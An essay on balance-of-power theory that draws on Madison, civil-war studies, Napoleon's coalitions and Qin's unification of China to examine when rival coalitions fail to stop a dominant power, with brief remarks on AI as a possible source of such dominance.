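Madison told Jefferson that his doctrine holds only within a "sphere of a mean extent". A majority can easily combine against the weaker party if the republic is too small, and if it is too large, people may find it too difficult to form "a defensive concert" against oppression by those who run the government. He also said that, under certain qualifications, the tyrant's maxim of divide and rule is the only policy that could make a republic just.

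Fragmentation can weaken a blocking coalition, depending on how willing its members are to join. Suppose a leader holds 45 per cent of all power and two equal rivals hold the rest. Both rivals must resist to outweigh the leader. If each is 80 per cent likely to resist, independently of the other, they succeed 64 per cent of the time. If eleven equal rivals share the same 55 per cent, at least ten must resist, and the chance of success falls to 32 per cent. A coalition of many small factions is reliable only if the typical member is very likely to join.

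A visible threat can make members that willing, since it gives them all the same reason to act at the same time. Balancing therefore suits cases where one organised faction is already close to dominance and the others can see it. Madison's mechanism works when no faction can dominate alone, so a would-be oppressor has to recruit many partners who want different things. It offers little protection against a faction that needs no partners, and it can help such a faction by keeping its opponents divided.

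Madison did not rely on the number of factions alone. In *The Federalist 51*, published in February 1788, he also wanted the branches of government to resist one another, which is much closer to balancing than having many factions is. "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition", he wrote, so each branch needs both the means to defend itself and officials with a personal motive to do so. A branch that depends on another for its salaries is independent in name only. Madison also wanted each branch to have as little say as possible in appointing the others' members, but he accepted exceptions for judges, because permanent tenure would soon stop them feeling dependent on whoever had appointed them. People who keep armed forces separate to prevent coups, or who propose AI models with different allegiances, rely on similar reasoning.

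Madison expected the legislature to be the strongest branch, so he wanted to split it into two chambers elected in different ways. He also suggested linking the executive to the weaker chamber, so that chamber would support the executive's rights. In effect, this builds a blocking coalition into the constitution. Its members are few and already organised, so they avoid the difficulty a scattered public would have resisting its rulers. The design thus uses many groups in society to prevent an oppressive majority, and a few strong institutions to check the government.

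### Evidence from civil wars

Voltaire's remark implies that two large groups are more dangerous than many small ones. Research on civil war partly tests this. Collier and Hoeffler (2004), in *Greed and grievance in civil war*, estimated the risk that a civil war would start within a five-year period, using data on 161 countries and 79 civil wars between 1960 and 1999. They counted a conflict as a civil war if it killed at least 1,000 people a year in combat and each side suffered at least 5 per cent of the deaths.

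They separated ethnic dominance, where the largest ethnic group makes up 45 to 90 per cent of the population, from fractionalization, which is high when there are many small groups. Their measure of fractionalization combined ethnic and religious divisions. With other characteristics at their average, dominance nearly doubled the risk, from about 9 to 16 per cent. The risk was roughly 4 per cent in the most fractionalized societies and 16 per cent in homogeneous ones.

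The result for dominance was fragile. It was significant only at the 10 per cent level in the main analysis and weakened when Collier and Hoeffler changed the 45–90 range. Dominance was also about as common before peaceful periods as before wars, so the effect appeared only after they adjusted for other differences between countries.

The result for fractionalization later reversed. Collier, Hoeffler and Rohner (2009), in *Beyond greed and grievance*, repeated the work with better data and 71 wars in their main analysis instead of 46. They found that doubling fractionalization from 18 to 36 per cent raised the risk of war from 4.6 to 6.7 per cent. Their results on population size fit Madison's case better. Doubling a country's population raised the risk by only about a fifth, whereas two separate countries, each with the original risk, would have nearly twice the chance of a war in at least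 one of them. But they attribute this to large states' advantages in deterring organised violence, which is a different explanation from Madison's.

Montalvo and Reynal-Querol (2005), in *Ethnic Polarization, Potential Conflict, and Civil Wars*, argue that earlier researchers had used the wrong measure, fractionalization. Fractionalization is the chance that two randomly chosen people belong to different groups, which equals 1 minus the sum of *s*² over all groups, where *s* is each group's share of the population. Polarization is 4 times the sum of *s*²(1 − *s*), which reaches its maximum of 1 with two equal groups.

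| Population | Fractionalization | Polarization |
|---|---|---|
| Two groups of 50% | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| One group of 90%, one of 10% | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| One group of 60%, eight of 5% | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Ten groups of 10% | 0.90 | 0.36 |

The first three populations all meet the definition of ethnic dominance, although a minority of 50 per cent can resist much better than eight minorities of 5 per cent. Their polarization differs, however. In data on 138 countries from 1960 to 1999, Montalvo and Reynal-Querol found that polarization predicted civil war, while dominance and fractionalization did not. Raising polarization from the average of 0.51 to Guinea's level of 0.84 almost doubled the probability of civil war. Guatemala, where 55 per cent of people were Ladino and 42 per cent Maya, scored 0.96 and had a long civil war.

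Differences in what groups fight over may explain some of the disagreement. Esteban, Mayoral and Ray (2012), in *Ethnicity and Conflict*, distinguish prizes that a whole group enjoys, such as political power or religious supremacy, from prizes that its members must divide, such as oil revenue. A small group gains more per person from a divisible prize, so having many small groups can encourage conflict over it. Two large groups are more dangerous when the prize is power.

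Their data on 138 countries from 1960 to 2008 support both predictions. Moving from the 20th to the 80th percentile of polarization raised the probability of conflict from about 13 to 29 per cent. The same change in fractionalization raised it from 12 to 25 per cent. They used a lower threshold of 25 battle deaths a year, so their results include many smaller conflicts. On this account, Voltaire was roughly right about struggles for supremacy, but many groups may still fight over money.

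Other researchers doubt that diversity matters much. Fearon and Laitin found that measures of cultural diversity don't explain where civil wars start, and that conditions favouring insurgency explain this better. *Segregation and the onset of civil war* finds that neither fractionalization nor polarization predicts larger wars once the analysis accounts for how geographically segregated ethnic groups are. Geography also matters in Madison's argument, because people who live close together can organise more easily.

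None of these studies measures domination directly. Collier and Hoeffler explained their 2004 result by arguing that diversity makes it harder for rebels to stay united, and rebels may be resisting an oppressive government. Peace in a divided society could therefore mean either that no faction wants to dominate or that one already does and the others cannot resist it.

### Small groups that are well organised

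Madison thought a majority could defeat a minority faction by voting against it. The economist Mancur Olson gave the best-known reason to doubt this in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Members of a large group are the most tempted to leave the work to others, because each person's contribution makes little difference. A small group whose members each have a lot at stake can organise more easily.

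Suppose a tariff costs ten million consumers $5 each and gives ten producers $5 million each. Any one producer could profitably spend $1 million defending it, while a consumer who spent even $10 fighting it would lose money. The consumers outnumber the producers by a million to one, but the producers may well win. A larger republic can make this worse, because it adds consumers and spreads the cost more thinly. The obstacles Madison wanted to put in the way of an unjust majority also hinder a majority trying to end a minority's privileges.

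Large groups sometimes overcome free-riding, often by offering members private benefits or punishing those who don't contribute. Esteban and colleagues inferred from their estimates that ethnic groups in conflict are highly cohesive, and suggested that free-riding may matter less there than theorists suppose. They also note a likely selection bias, since groups that fail to organise rarely reach open conflict.

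Pluralists, who see democratic politics as competition among many groups, accept that organised minorities have great influence but doubt that any one of them controls everything. The political scientist Robert Dahl tested this in New Haven, Connecticut, for his book *Who Governs?* (1961). He traced decisions on urban redevelopment, public schools and party nominations, and found that different people mostly influenced each one. Money, votes, expertise and popularity were unequally distributed, but people who had much of one often lacked another. Most citizens also left much of their potential influence unused, so a group that felt threatened could use more of it.

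Dahl's reply brings balancing back into Madison's republic, because citizens' unused influence works like the strength of factions that have not yet joined a coalition. His argument holds only if no single resource can be used to gain all the others and people notice the threat. The political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz objected in 1962 that powerful groups can keep an issue from ever coming up for decision. A study of decisions would miss that kind of power, and so might the citizens whose unused influence is supposed to check it. Dahl later put more weight on the political power of large companies.

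## Coalitions against dominant powers in Europe, 1495 to 1945

European states had no common government to protect the weak from the strong, so they had to rely on their own armies and on allies. Between 1495 and 1945, four powers seemed likely at some point to dominate the continent: the Habsburg dynasty, France under Louis XIV, France under Napoleon, and Germany. Other states formed coalitions against each of them, and none kept control for long. This record is the main historical support for the argument that many factions prevent domination by one.

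By 1519 the Habsburg emperor Charles V had inherited Spain, the Netherlands, Austria and much of Italy. His army captured the French king in 1525, and the next year the pope, Venice and Florence joined France against him. A century later Catholic France, governed by a cardinal, fought the Catholic Habsburgs alongside Protestant Sweden and the Dutch.

The last coalition against Louis XIV, which fought from 1701, also had to avoid creating a new dominant power. It backed an Austrian archduke to stop Louis's grandson from inheriting the Spanish empire. In 1711 the archduke unexpectedly inherited Austria as well, so victory would have reunited most of Charles V's lands under one ruler. Britain, whose government already wanted to end the war, made peace in 1713. It accepted the grandson as king of Spain on condition that France and Spain never had the same ruler. Like the Athenians in Hume's account,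 the British stopped helping a partner that was about to become too strong.

Germany fought coalitions in both world wars, but the second coalition formed late. For a year after France fell in June 1940, Britain was the only great power at war with Germany. The Soviet Union supplied Germany with grain and oil until Germany invaded it in 1941. The United States was already sending Britain weapons, but entered the war only after Japan attacked it and Germany declared war on it. The Axis powers left the coalition's two strongest members little choice but to fight.

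Scholars disagree about why the response was so slow. Schweller describes a dispute between Robert Kaufman, who blames the constraints of democratic politics, and Walt, who replies that Hitler's intentions were ambiguous until the Munich agreement of 1938 and that the democracies responded vigorously from March 1939. Levy (2022), in *Research Summary*, describes work with Norrin Ripsman arguing that British leaders appeased Germany to buy time, because they expected the distribution of power to shift in their favour by the late 1930s. If so, they had noticed the threat but thought it would be easier to counter later.

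### The wars against France, 1792 to 1815

The wars against revolutionary and Napoleonic France show in more detail how coalitions fail. The wars began in April 1792, when France declared war on Austria, and ended soon after the Battle of Waterloo in June 1815. France's four main opponents never all fought it at the same time before 1813.

| Coalition | Main opponents fighting France | Main opponents not fighting |
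|---|---|---|
| First, 1792–97 | Austria, Britain, Prussia (until 1795) | Russia |
| Second, 1798–1802 | Britain, Austria (until 1801), Russia (until 1800) | Prussia |
| Third, 1805 | Britain, Austria, Russia | Prussia |
| Fourth, 1806–07 | Britain, Prussia, Russia | Austria |
| Fifth, 1809 | Britain, Austria | Prussia, Russia |
| Sixth, 1813–14 | Britain, Austria, Prussia, Russia | None |

**The first coalition** also included Spain, Portugal, Naples and the Dutch Republic. France had begun conscripting men on a huge scale, while its enemies still relied on smaller professional armies. Prussia accepted a British subsidy in 1794, did little fighting in return, and made a separate peace in 1795. It had suffered losses in the Rhineland, and it also wanted troops in the east, where it was dividing up what remained of Poland with Austria and Russia. Prussia then stayed at peace with France for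 eleven years, leaving others to resist it.

Spain also made peace in 1795 and became France's ally the following year. Austria fought on until Napoleon Bonaparte, then a general, defeated it in Italy. In the peace of 1797, Austria gave up Belgium and Lombardy but received most of the territory of the neutral Republic of Venice.

**The second coalition** drove the French out of most of northern Italy in 1799 with Russian and Austrian troops, but Russia and Austria quarrelled and Tsar Paul withdrew his army. France then defeated Austria at Marengo and Hohenlinden in 1800. Britain, left without a major ally, made peace in 1802, but its war with France resumed after 14 months.

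**The third coalition** collapsed within months. In October 1805, Napoleon captured an Austrian army at Ulm before the main Russian force could arrive, and in December he beat the Austrians and Russians together at Austerlitz. Bavaria had joined him that summer, and gained territory and a royal crown for its ruler. Prussia had sent an envoy to Napoleon with what amounted to an ultimatum, but the envoy had not delivered it by the time of Austerlitz. Prussia switched from buck-passing to bandwagoning about two weeks after the battle, when the envoy signed a treaty that gave it Hanover, a possession of the British king.

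Prussia's new position didn't last, because French troops stayed in Germany and Napoleon offered to return Hanover to Britain. Prussia went to war in 1806, beginning **the fourth coalition** a year after it could have fought beside an undefeated Austria. Napoleon's forces destroyed the Prussian army at Jena and Auerstedt before Russian help arrived. After Napoleon defeated Russia at Friedland in 1807, Tsar Alexander became his ally and joined the Continental System, a ban on trade with Britain. Prussia lost about half its territory, while Russia was left free to attack Sweden and took Finland.

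**The fifth coalition** was smaller still. Austria attacked in 1809, while a revolt in Spain and a British force in Portugal tied down one of Napoleon's armies. Prussia stayed out, and Russia was formally allied with Napoleon. Austria lost at Wagram and gave up more territory, and the next year the Austrian emperor's daughter married Napoleon. When Napoleon invaded Russia in 1812, both Austria and Prussia sent troops to help him.

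In 1794 Lazare Carnot, who had organised the revolutionary armies, warned that annexing more territory would weaken France and "prepare an interminable war". Schweller contrasts him with Napoleon, who, like other would-be conquerors, expected success to attract followers. Napoleon also thought he needed new victories to keep his power. The prospect of a coalition is a weak deterrent to a leader who expects success to attract followers, so the fifth step of the balancing argument, in which the growing faction holds back, may fail.

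### Did these states bandwagon?

The political scientists Richard Rosecrance and Chih-Cheng Lo argued in 1996 that the European states largely failed to balance against Napoleon before 1813, even though their combined power was more than enough. In their account, he kept them apart by rewarding states that stayed out of coalitions and credibly threatening those that joined.

Whiteneck (2001), in *Long-term bandwagoning and short-term balancing*, replies that most of these states cooperated with France only after it had beaten them. Austria settled in 1801 with French troops about 40 miles from Vienna, and Russia allied with France after losing at Friedland. In his view, a state has not chosen to bandwagon if it submits under military force and resumes fighting as soon as it can.

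He also presents the choice as a game between France and a continental state such as Austria. France can offer a reward or threaten punishment, and the other state can join a British-led coalition or stay out. France does better by threatening, whatever the other state does. The other state's best reply to a threat depends on how much Britain helps. Outcomes are ranked from 1 (worst) to 4 (best). If Britain offers little help, staying out is worth 2 to the threatened state and joining is worth 1. With active British support in money, ships and troops, staying out is worth 1 and joining is worth 4.

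The game explains why a state that wants to resist might wait, but not everything that happened. Prussia stayed out in both 1795 and 1805, even though Britain was fighting and paying subsidies. Bavaria chose France before the fighting in 1805 had begun, and Russia's seizure of Finland looks like an act of profit as well as submission. Whiteneck is probably right about Austria, which returned to the war repeatedly, but Prussia and the smaller German states fit Rosecrance and Lo's account better.

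Local rivalries help explain Prussia's choices. Frendem (2016), in *Great Power Politics in Multipolar Systems*, argues that a state must worry about its neighbours as well as a potential hegemon. Resisting the hegemon uses up forces the state may need against a neighbour, and gives the neighbour a chance to side with the hegemon. Prussia and Austria had fought each other three times since 1740, and each had reason to fear that the other would gain from its losses.

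Byun (2021), in *Regional security cooperation against hegemonic threats*, finds that weaker states are slow to cooperate when doing so would mainly strengthen a more powerful neighbour. His evidence comes from France's reluctance to rearm West Germany after 1945, even though both countries feared the Soviet Union. Likewise, in the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, a faction may refuse to join a winning coalition because of what its partners could do to it afterwards.

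### Why the coalition of 1813 held

The most important change was the destruction of Napoleon's army in Russia. W. W. Norton's *Europe in the Nineteenth Century* puts the army at 110,000 when it reached Moscow and 10,000 when it left Russian territory. It had set out with around 600,000 men, including the troops on its flanks. Napoleon raised new armies within months, but he could not quickly replace his experienced soldiers and cavalry horses. The desire to be on the winning side, which had helped him in 1805, now worked against him. Prussia changed sides early in 1813, Austria followed in August after trying to mediate, and Bavaria left him in October, just before he lost the largest battle of the wars, at Leipzig.

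The allies had also learned how to avoid being beaten one at a time. Under a plan they agreed on in July 1813, any army facing Napoleon himself would retreat while the others attacked his marshals. Earlier coalitions had often lost a member after a single decisive battle, but this one spread its forces so that one defeat would not end the war. The coalition kept fighting after Napoleon defeated it at Dresden in August.

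British subsidies made it easier for the other members to stay in the coalition. According to Whiteneck, they came to £9.5 million between 1793 and 1802 and £23.25 million between 1803 and 1812. Historians usually put the total up to the end of the wars at about £66 million, which would mean that Britain paid roughly half of it after 1812. Britain could borrow far more than its allies, and its navy made it very hard for Napoleon to invade. It could therefore keep fighting after every coalition defeat on land and pay for the next attempt.

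Separate peaces had also lost their appeal, since Prussia's neutrality and Austria's marriage alliance had not made either country secure. Napoleon several times passed up terms that would have left him on the throne and might have split the coalition. In the Treaty of Chaumont of March 1814, Britain, Austria, Prussia and Russia each promised to keep 150,000 men in the field and not to make peace separately. Britain promised another £5 million. The treaty was to last for 20 years, and the allies fought together again when Napoleon returned from exile in 1815.

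It is hard to say how much the treaty and the plan would have achieved without the disaster in Russia. The coalition of 1813 did many things better than its predecessors, but it also faced a weaker enemy, because Napoleon's decision to invade Russia had damaged his power more than any of the first five coalitions had.

The victors did not then dominate Europe together. They left France a great power, and when they quarrelled over Poland and Saxony, Britain and Austria made a secret alliance with France in January 1815 against Prussia and Russia. According to the online encyclopedia EHNE, the powers had concluded from the wars that they must not let any major power be annihilated, as Prussia and Austria nearly had been. Preserving France gave each victor another possible partner against the others.

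Balancing prevented a lasting French empire, but it took more than two decades, and Napoleon dominated most of the continent for about five years of that time. Estimates of war deaths from 1803 to 1815, including civilians, range from about 3.5 million to 6 million. The burden of fighting also fell unevenly. Britain was at war with France for about 20 of the 22 years after 1793, while Prussia avoided the fighting for long periods and still shared in the victory.

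### How often states balance against a leading land power

Famous wars are a biased sample, because historians remember leaders who provoked a coalition better than those who did not. In their 2002 conference paper *Hegemonic Threats and Great Power Balancing in Europe, 1494/5-2000*, Levy and Thompson observed that researchers had rarely if ever tested systematically whether states balance against concentrations of power. In 2005 they published their test, which covered 1495 to 1999.

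One study found that the great powers had generally balanced against hegemonic threats in Europe. A later paper, *Land Powers, Sea Powers, and the Evolution of Balancing* (Levy and Thompson, 2007), found that this pattern holds for land powers that were approaching hegemony, but not for weaker ones that were merely in the lead.

This is sensible in some ways, since coalitions are expensive and most leading states never come close to dominating the others. But it leaves less time to act. By the formula given earlier, a leader with 20 per cent of all power has to quadruple its strength to equal all the others combined, if they do not grow, while a leader with 40 per cent has to grow by only half. At 3 per cent a year that would take about 14 years, but a leader that doubled its strength every year would do it in seven months. European states could often risk waiting because power shifted slowly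 and because they could rebuild after losing a war.

The finding about how often states balance does not show whether balancing works, because a coalition can form and still lose, as five did against France. Levy notes that balancing prevented hegemony in Europe but not in some other continental systems, including ancient China. Even in Europe there were only a few serious bids for hegemony in five centuries, and the coalitions that defeated them usually depended on Britain, Russia or the United States, which had resources the leading power could not easily reach.

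### Why leading sea powers met less resistance

Britain was the strongest naval power in the world for most of the period from the early eighteenth century to the Second World War, yet it rarely faced a coalition like those against France. *Balancing on Land and at Sea* (Levy and Thompson, 2010) found that, over five centuries, great powers allied against the leading sea power much less often than against a leading land power in Europe. When naval power was more concentrated, coalitions against the leader were fewer and smaller. Alliances with the leading sea power were also larger and more frequent than alliances against it.

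A simple version of balancing theory predicts the reverse, that a stronger leader should provoke more resistance. Levy and Thompson's explanation is that a leading land power can grow by taking its neighbours' territory, while sea powers are more interested in access to markets than in conquering other great powers. They conclude that the lack of a coalition against the United States after the Cold War is no great puzzle, because the theory was never meant to cover a leading sea power.

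Geography also matters in Walt's account of threat. As Schweller summarises it, states respond to a combination of a rival's total power, its distance from them, its ability to attack and how aggressive its intentions seem. A navy can blockade a port or seize a colony, but it cannot occupy Vienna or Berlin. Britain could therefore have great overall power and still threaten Austria less than France did with an army on the border.

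The sea power may also keep its rivals too busy to challenge it. Frendem argues that continental states can seldom afford large navies because they threaten one another, and that offshore states try to preserve this situation by promising support to some continental powers and threatening others to prevent strong alliances between them. On this view, no coalition formed against Britain partly because of British policy, so the absence of one does not show that the other states were content with Britain's lead.

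The two findings are not fully independent, because the same alliance can count toward both, and this could explain part of the contrast between them. When Austria joined Britain against France in 1805, it was balancing against the leading land power and also allying with the leading sea power. The more often states needed help against a land power, the more often they would ally with the strongest sea power, whatever they thought of its intentions.

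States did sometimes resist Britain at sea. France, Spain and the Dutch Republic fought it during the American War of Independence, and Britain lost most of its American colonies, which shows that such a coalition could succeed. In 1800 Tsar Paul of Russia formed a league with Prussia, Sweden and Denmark to protect neutral shipping from the British navy. The league dissolved within months, after Paul was murdered and the British attacked the Danish fleet at Copenhagen.

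A leading power can also dominate some states while seeming harmless to those best able to resist it. Britain's interest in trade did not stop it from conquering most of India between the 1750s and the 1850s. The conquest provoked no lasting coalition of European powers, and the Indian states that lost their independence had too little outside help to prevent it.

If distance kept the other great powers from combining against a sea power like Britain, a leader that could coerce them from afar should meet more resistance than Britain did. If Britain's limited aims and interest in trade reassured them, other powers might stay passive toward a similar leader until its aims changed, by which time it could be too strong to stop. The same problem could arise with any leader whose advantage comes from commerce or technology, including AI, if others benefit from its products and see no army at their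 borders.

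## The conquest of China by Qin and other failures of balancing

In 221 BCE Qin finished conquering its six rivals and founded the first Chinese empire. Until about 257 BCE, the six together held more territory than Qin. Their statesmen called the policy of uniting the weaker states against Qin *hezong*.

Balancing worked in China for centuries before Qin's conquest. *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics* (Hui, 2004) compares China between 656 and 221 BCE with Europe between 1495 and 1815, and finds that the two systems had much in common. In 656 BCE the state of Qi led an alliance that checked the expansion of the southern state of Chu. Over nearly four centuries Chu, Qi, Jin, Wu and Wei each became strong enough to seek dominance, and each failed. Wei, for example, attacked Zhao in 354 BCE and Han ten years later, and both times Qi intervened and defeated Wei. When Qi seemed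 likely to dominate, an alliance crushed it in 284 BCE.

### Qin's reforms

For much of this period Qin was one of the weaker powers and fought mainly to defend itself. It lost important land along the Yellow River to Wei between 419 and 385 BCE. Its rise began in 356 BCE with the reforms of the minister Shang Yang.

Qin replaced hereditary nobles with appointed officials and divided the country into prefectures, counties, townships and villages so that the court could reach individual households. It gave land to every registered man, taxed almost everything he produced above subsistence and made him liable for military service. Soldiers could earn land, honours and servants by winning, while those who deserted or surrendered faced torture or death.

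Most of these measures came from other states, especially Wei, but Qin applied them more thoroughly. Because Qin had recently been weak, its rulers could claim fairly plausibly that they only wanted to regain its place among the great powers.

Hui counted the wars that involved at least one great power. Qin started 11 of the 161 wars (7 per cent) between 656 and 357 BCE. Between 356 and 221 BCE it started 51 of 95 (54 per cent), and it won 47 of those 51.

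### Why the alliances failed

Qin attacked other states 51 times, but they responded with an alliance only eight times. Qin defeated or broke up five of these alliances. The other three defeated Qin, but never badly enough to stop its growth.

One reason is that Qin was not obviously the main threat at first. Qi was stronger until 288 BCE, and Qin helped turn the other states against it. The alliance of 284 BCE successfully balanced against Qi, but it also ruined one of the states best able to resist Qin. Hui thinks Qin was the unmistakable threat from that point on. By then, Han and Wei were no longer great powers either, having lost their best troops to Qin in 293 BCE.

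The six states also kept attacking one another. Wars among them made up 27 of the 95 great-power wars after 356 BCE, and Hui thinks her counting method understates the number. Qin often invaded a state that was already fighting a neighbour. Zhang Yi, a Qin diplomat, told the king that *hezong* was impractical because "even blood brothers fight over money".

Qin offered separate deals to break up alliances, and it didn't always honour them. In 312 BCE it was still weaker than Qi and Chu, which were allies. It promised Chu 600 *li* of land (a *li* was about half a kilometre) if Chu would abandon Qi. Chu did so, and Qin handed over only 6 *li*. The king of Chu launched two badly planned campaigns in revenge. Qi didn't intervene, and Chu lost both campaigns, along with 600 *li* of land and two cities.

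After 284 BCE, Zhao had the best chance of resisting Qin. It had created a strong cavalry force in 307 BCE, but used it to conquer a smaller neighbour and expand northwards. When Qin wanted to invade Chu in 279 BCE, it asked Zhao for peace so that nobody would attack it from behind. Zhao agreed, and Qin took the western half of Chu. Zhao fought Qin only when Qin attacked it in 262 BCE. Zhao's army held out for two years, until Qin bribed officials at the Zhao court to get the army's able commander dismissed. Zhao then suffered a crushing defeat.

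Qin used the same method to break the last effective alliance. In 247 BCE a general from Wei led a joint army that pushed Qin's forces back to the Yellow River. It was the only anti-Qin alliance with a single commander. Qin bribed officials in Wei to spread a rumour that the general wanted the throne. Wei's king dismissed him, and the alliance dissolved.

### How one conquest helped with the next

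Qin had to fight farther from home as it moved east, which should have made each conquest harder than the last. It therefore took nearby land first, in small pieces, and used it to supply the next campaign. Its officials turned conquered areas into prefectures and counties. This was easier because the other states already had fairly centralised governments, which Qin could take over.

Qin also killed defeated soldiers in large numbers so that its rivals could not rebuild their armies. To see how much this can matter, suppose a leader begins with 20 units of strength, while its rivals have 80 between them and lose 5 in each war. The table shows how many wars it takes for the leader to equal its rivals combined.

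| | The others cannot replace their losses | The others replace their losses after each war |
|---|---|---|
| The leader gains all 5 units | 6 wars | 12 wars |
| The leader gains only 1 unit | 10 wars | 60 wars |

Qin was close to the top left of the table. In Europe, defeated powers such as Prussia and Austria repeatedly rebuilt their armies, so even a long run of French victories didn't give France lasting dominance.

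The weakened states had all made some reforms of their own, but they found it increasingly hard to copy Qin because their losses of land and soldiers left them with fewer resources for reform. Han and Wei eventually gave up territory without fighting. Such transfers can save a state in Niou and Ordeshook's model, but Qin was still growing, so each one brought Qin closer to outweighing the rest.

Qin held about half of the Warring States' territory by 257 BCE. Hui thinks that even the other six states combined were no longer a match for it, although the allied victory over Qin in 247 BCE suggests that a well-led alliance could still win. But states had less and less incentive to join one. The philosopher Han Fei, who lived through these decades, argued that a state that sided with Qin would gradually lose its land, while a state that joined an alliance would exhaust itself rescuing neighbours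 that Qin was about to annex anyway.

In 236 BCE Qin switched to rapid conquest. Its strategist Li Si had warned the king that the other states might recover and form another alliance if he continued slowly. Qin bribed officials in the remaining states to prevent this, then conquered Han in 230 BCE, Zhao in 228, Wei in 225, Chu in 223 and Yan in 222. Qi, the farthest east, had largely kept out of the others' wars since its defeat in 284 BCE, and when Qin conquered it last, no other state was left to help.

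### Why Europe did not go the same way

Hui's answer begins with how European rulers paid for war. From the 1490s, France and the Habsburgs hired mercenaries, borrowed heavily and sold public offices. She calls these measures "self-weakening expedients" because they produced soldiers and cash quickly but used up future revenue and left armies and taxes in private hands. Unpaid mercenaries mutinied, and even the strongest states struggled to win decisively or to profit from their conquests. In her view, Europe's early balance of power therefore existed partly because its states were weak.

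The French Revolution removed many of these obstacles, and Hui thinks Napoleon came close to repeating Qin's success. She attributes his failure partly to these differences.

| | Qin | Napoleonic France |
|---|---|---|
| Reforms | Drew on methods that Chinese states had developed over centuries | Mostly new to Europe, which alarmed other states |
| Army for a major invasion | 600,000 men against Chu, all from its own population | 600,000 men against Russia, about half from allies |
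| Defeated armies | Often massacred | Usually spared, since France might need them as allies |
| Conquered states | Centralised enough to become prefectures | Harder to administer |

Hui rejects the view that geography made conquest easier in China than in Europe, because mountains and large rivers separated the Chinese states too. The argument is convincing about mountains but less so about the sea, since no Chinese state had Britain's combination of a secure island, a strong navy and enough money to pay for one coalition after another.

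Other scholars put less weight on reforms. Qi Haixia, in *Balancing in Ancient China*, cites the sociologist Dingxin Zhao, who objects that Chinese states also took self-defeating measures early in the period. She argues that Qin's strategy was the key difference. Qin allied with distant states while attacking nearby ones, and annexed rivals in a way that kept other states from seeing how dangerous it was. Any explanation based on reforms must also account for Wei, which reformed before Qin and still lost to Qi.

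The two accounts are easy to combine, since Hui also emphasises deception and separate deals. Strategy probably better explains why large coalitions were so rare while Qin was still weak enough to stop. But Qin is unlikely to have seemed harmless after it destroyed the armies of Han and Wei in 293 BCE. From then on, Qin's ability to use what it conquered and its rivals' inability to recover probably mattered more.

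### Is balance the normal state of affairs?

To see whether China was an exception, Wohlforth, Little and colleagues (2007), in *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History*, studied eight cases covering more than 2,000 years of international politics outside modern Europe. They found no general tendency for systems to return to balance. The cases include the Assyrian empire, the Greek cities and Persia, ancient India, the Americas before and after European contact, East Asia from 1300 to 1900, and China, which Hui contributed.

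The companion book, *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007), defines the terms. A system is balanced if it has two or more leading powers. Hegemony means that one state effectively controls the foreign policy of others, and a system is mainly hierarchical if one state dominates most of it militarily and politically. An alliance counts as balancing only if it aims to stop a state that might dominate the whole system. A state that sides with such a state against a local enemy is bandwagoning, even if it fears the local enemy more.

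The book also covers a larger set of more than 40 systems over 7,500 years and counts the decades each spent with one, two or several leading powers. According to *What can history tell us about the future of international relations?* (2019), an Oxford University Press blog post on the research, balanced and unbalanced systems were about equally common over time, and Europe was exceptional in never having a single dominant power.

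This is strong evidence against the idea that balance is the normal condition. It is weaker evidence of how easily one state can become dominant, because the share of time under dominance also depends on how long dominance lasts. If a balance lasts 500 years and then gives way to an empire that lasts another 500, one state is dominant for half the time, but the chance of a breakdown in any one decade of balance was only about 2 per cent. A dominant state may also be weaker than all the others combined, so some of the decades of dominance fall short of decisive power as defined here.

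### What decided the outcome

Kaufman and colleagues emphasise how hard collective action is. States nearest the leading state may submit to avoid destruction, while distant ones leave the fighting to others. Local quarrels make cooperation harder still. In the 730s BCE, for example, King Ahaz of Judah asked Assyria for help against his neighbours, Israel and Damascus. Assyria destroyed Damascus within a few years and Israel about a decade later, and Judah became its vassal.

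Uncertainty has a similar effect. When several states want to dominate, resisting one can help another to dominate, as happened when the Chinese states turned on Qi. The group also found that leaders were more likely to succeed if they could govern and tax what they conquered, which better administration and faster communication made easier. Rivals could adopt the same methods, but officials and nobles who stood to lose from reform often resisted it.

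New powers from outside could restore a balance. Russia and the United States did so in Europe. Assyria fell in 612 BCE to Babylon and the Medes, a people from the Iranian highlands who had only recently become a major power. Expanding empires can create such opponents by giving tribes on their borders a reason to form states.

Geography had no consistent effect across the cases. The Aegean Sea hindered Persia's expansion into Greece, but the Romans used the whole Mediterranean as a route for troops and messages.

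### Rome and the danger of outside help

Hume blamed Rome's success on powers that neglected the common danger because of their own quarrels. In the crisis of 201–200 BCE, to which the book devotes a chapter, some powers also helped Rome by balancing against others. Macedon and the Seleucid empire, which ruled much of western Asia, were taking territory from Egypt, whose king was a child. Rhodes and Pergamum, two smaller Greek states, feared that they would be next and appealed to Rome. Rome had just defeated Carthage and was still a distant power to most Greeks.

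Rome beat Macedon in 197 BCE and the Seleucids in 190 BCE. By 188 BCE no other Mediterranean state could match it. The smaller Greek states had correctly identified the threats nearest to them, but they allied with Rome against those threats and ended up under Roman domination.

Rome was also good at absorbing the Italian communities it defeated, requiring them to supply soldiers and giving some of them citizenship. Hannibal destroyed several Roman armies between 218 and 216 BCE, but most of these communities stayed loyal and Rome raised new armies. Rome owed much of its success to this ability to replace its losses. Qin had made itself hard to stop in a different way, by preventing its enemies from recovering.

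### Can the theory be saved?

Defenders of balance-of-power theory object that some of these systems were not a fair test because they were open to outsiders. Rome, for example, came from outside the Greek world. But European states also relied on powers at or beyond the edge of their system, so excluding open systems would remove much of the theory's best evidence. The objection also doesn't apply to China, where Qin had belonged to the system for centuries before it conquered the other states.

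Another reply is that a balance may return later. China did split into competing states again after Qin unified it, contrary to the blog post from Oxford University Press. The Qin dynasty fell in 206 BCE, only 15 years after unification, and the Han dynasty soon rebuilt the empire. But Motin examines two later periods, in the third and sixth centuries CE, when three states divided China among them.

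These cases show that even a very successful conquest need not be permanent. That is little help to the conquered, because the first of the two periods began about four centuries after Qin's victory, and by then none of the six states had regained lasting independence. A theory that allows a balance to take that long to form is also nearly impossible to refute, and it is of little use for predicting whether rivals will stop a leader in time.

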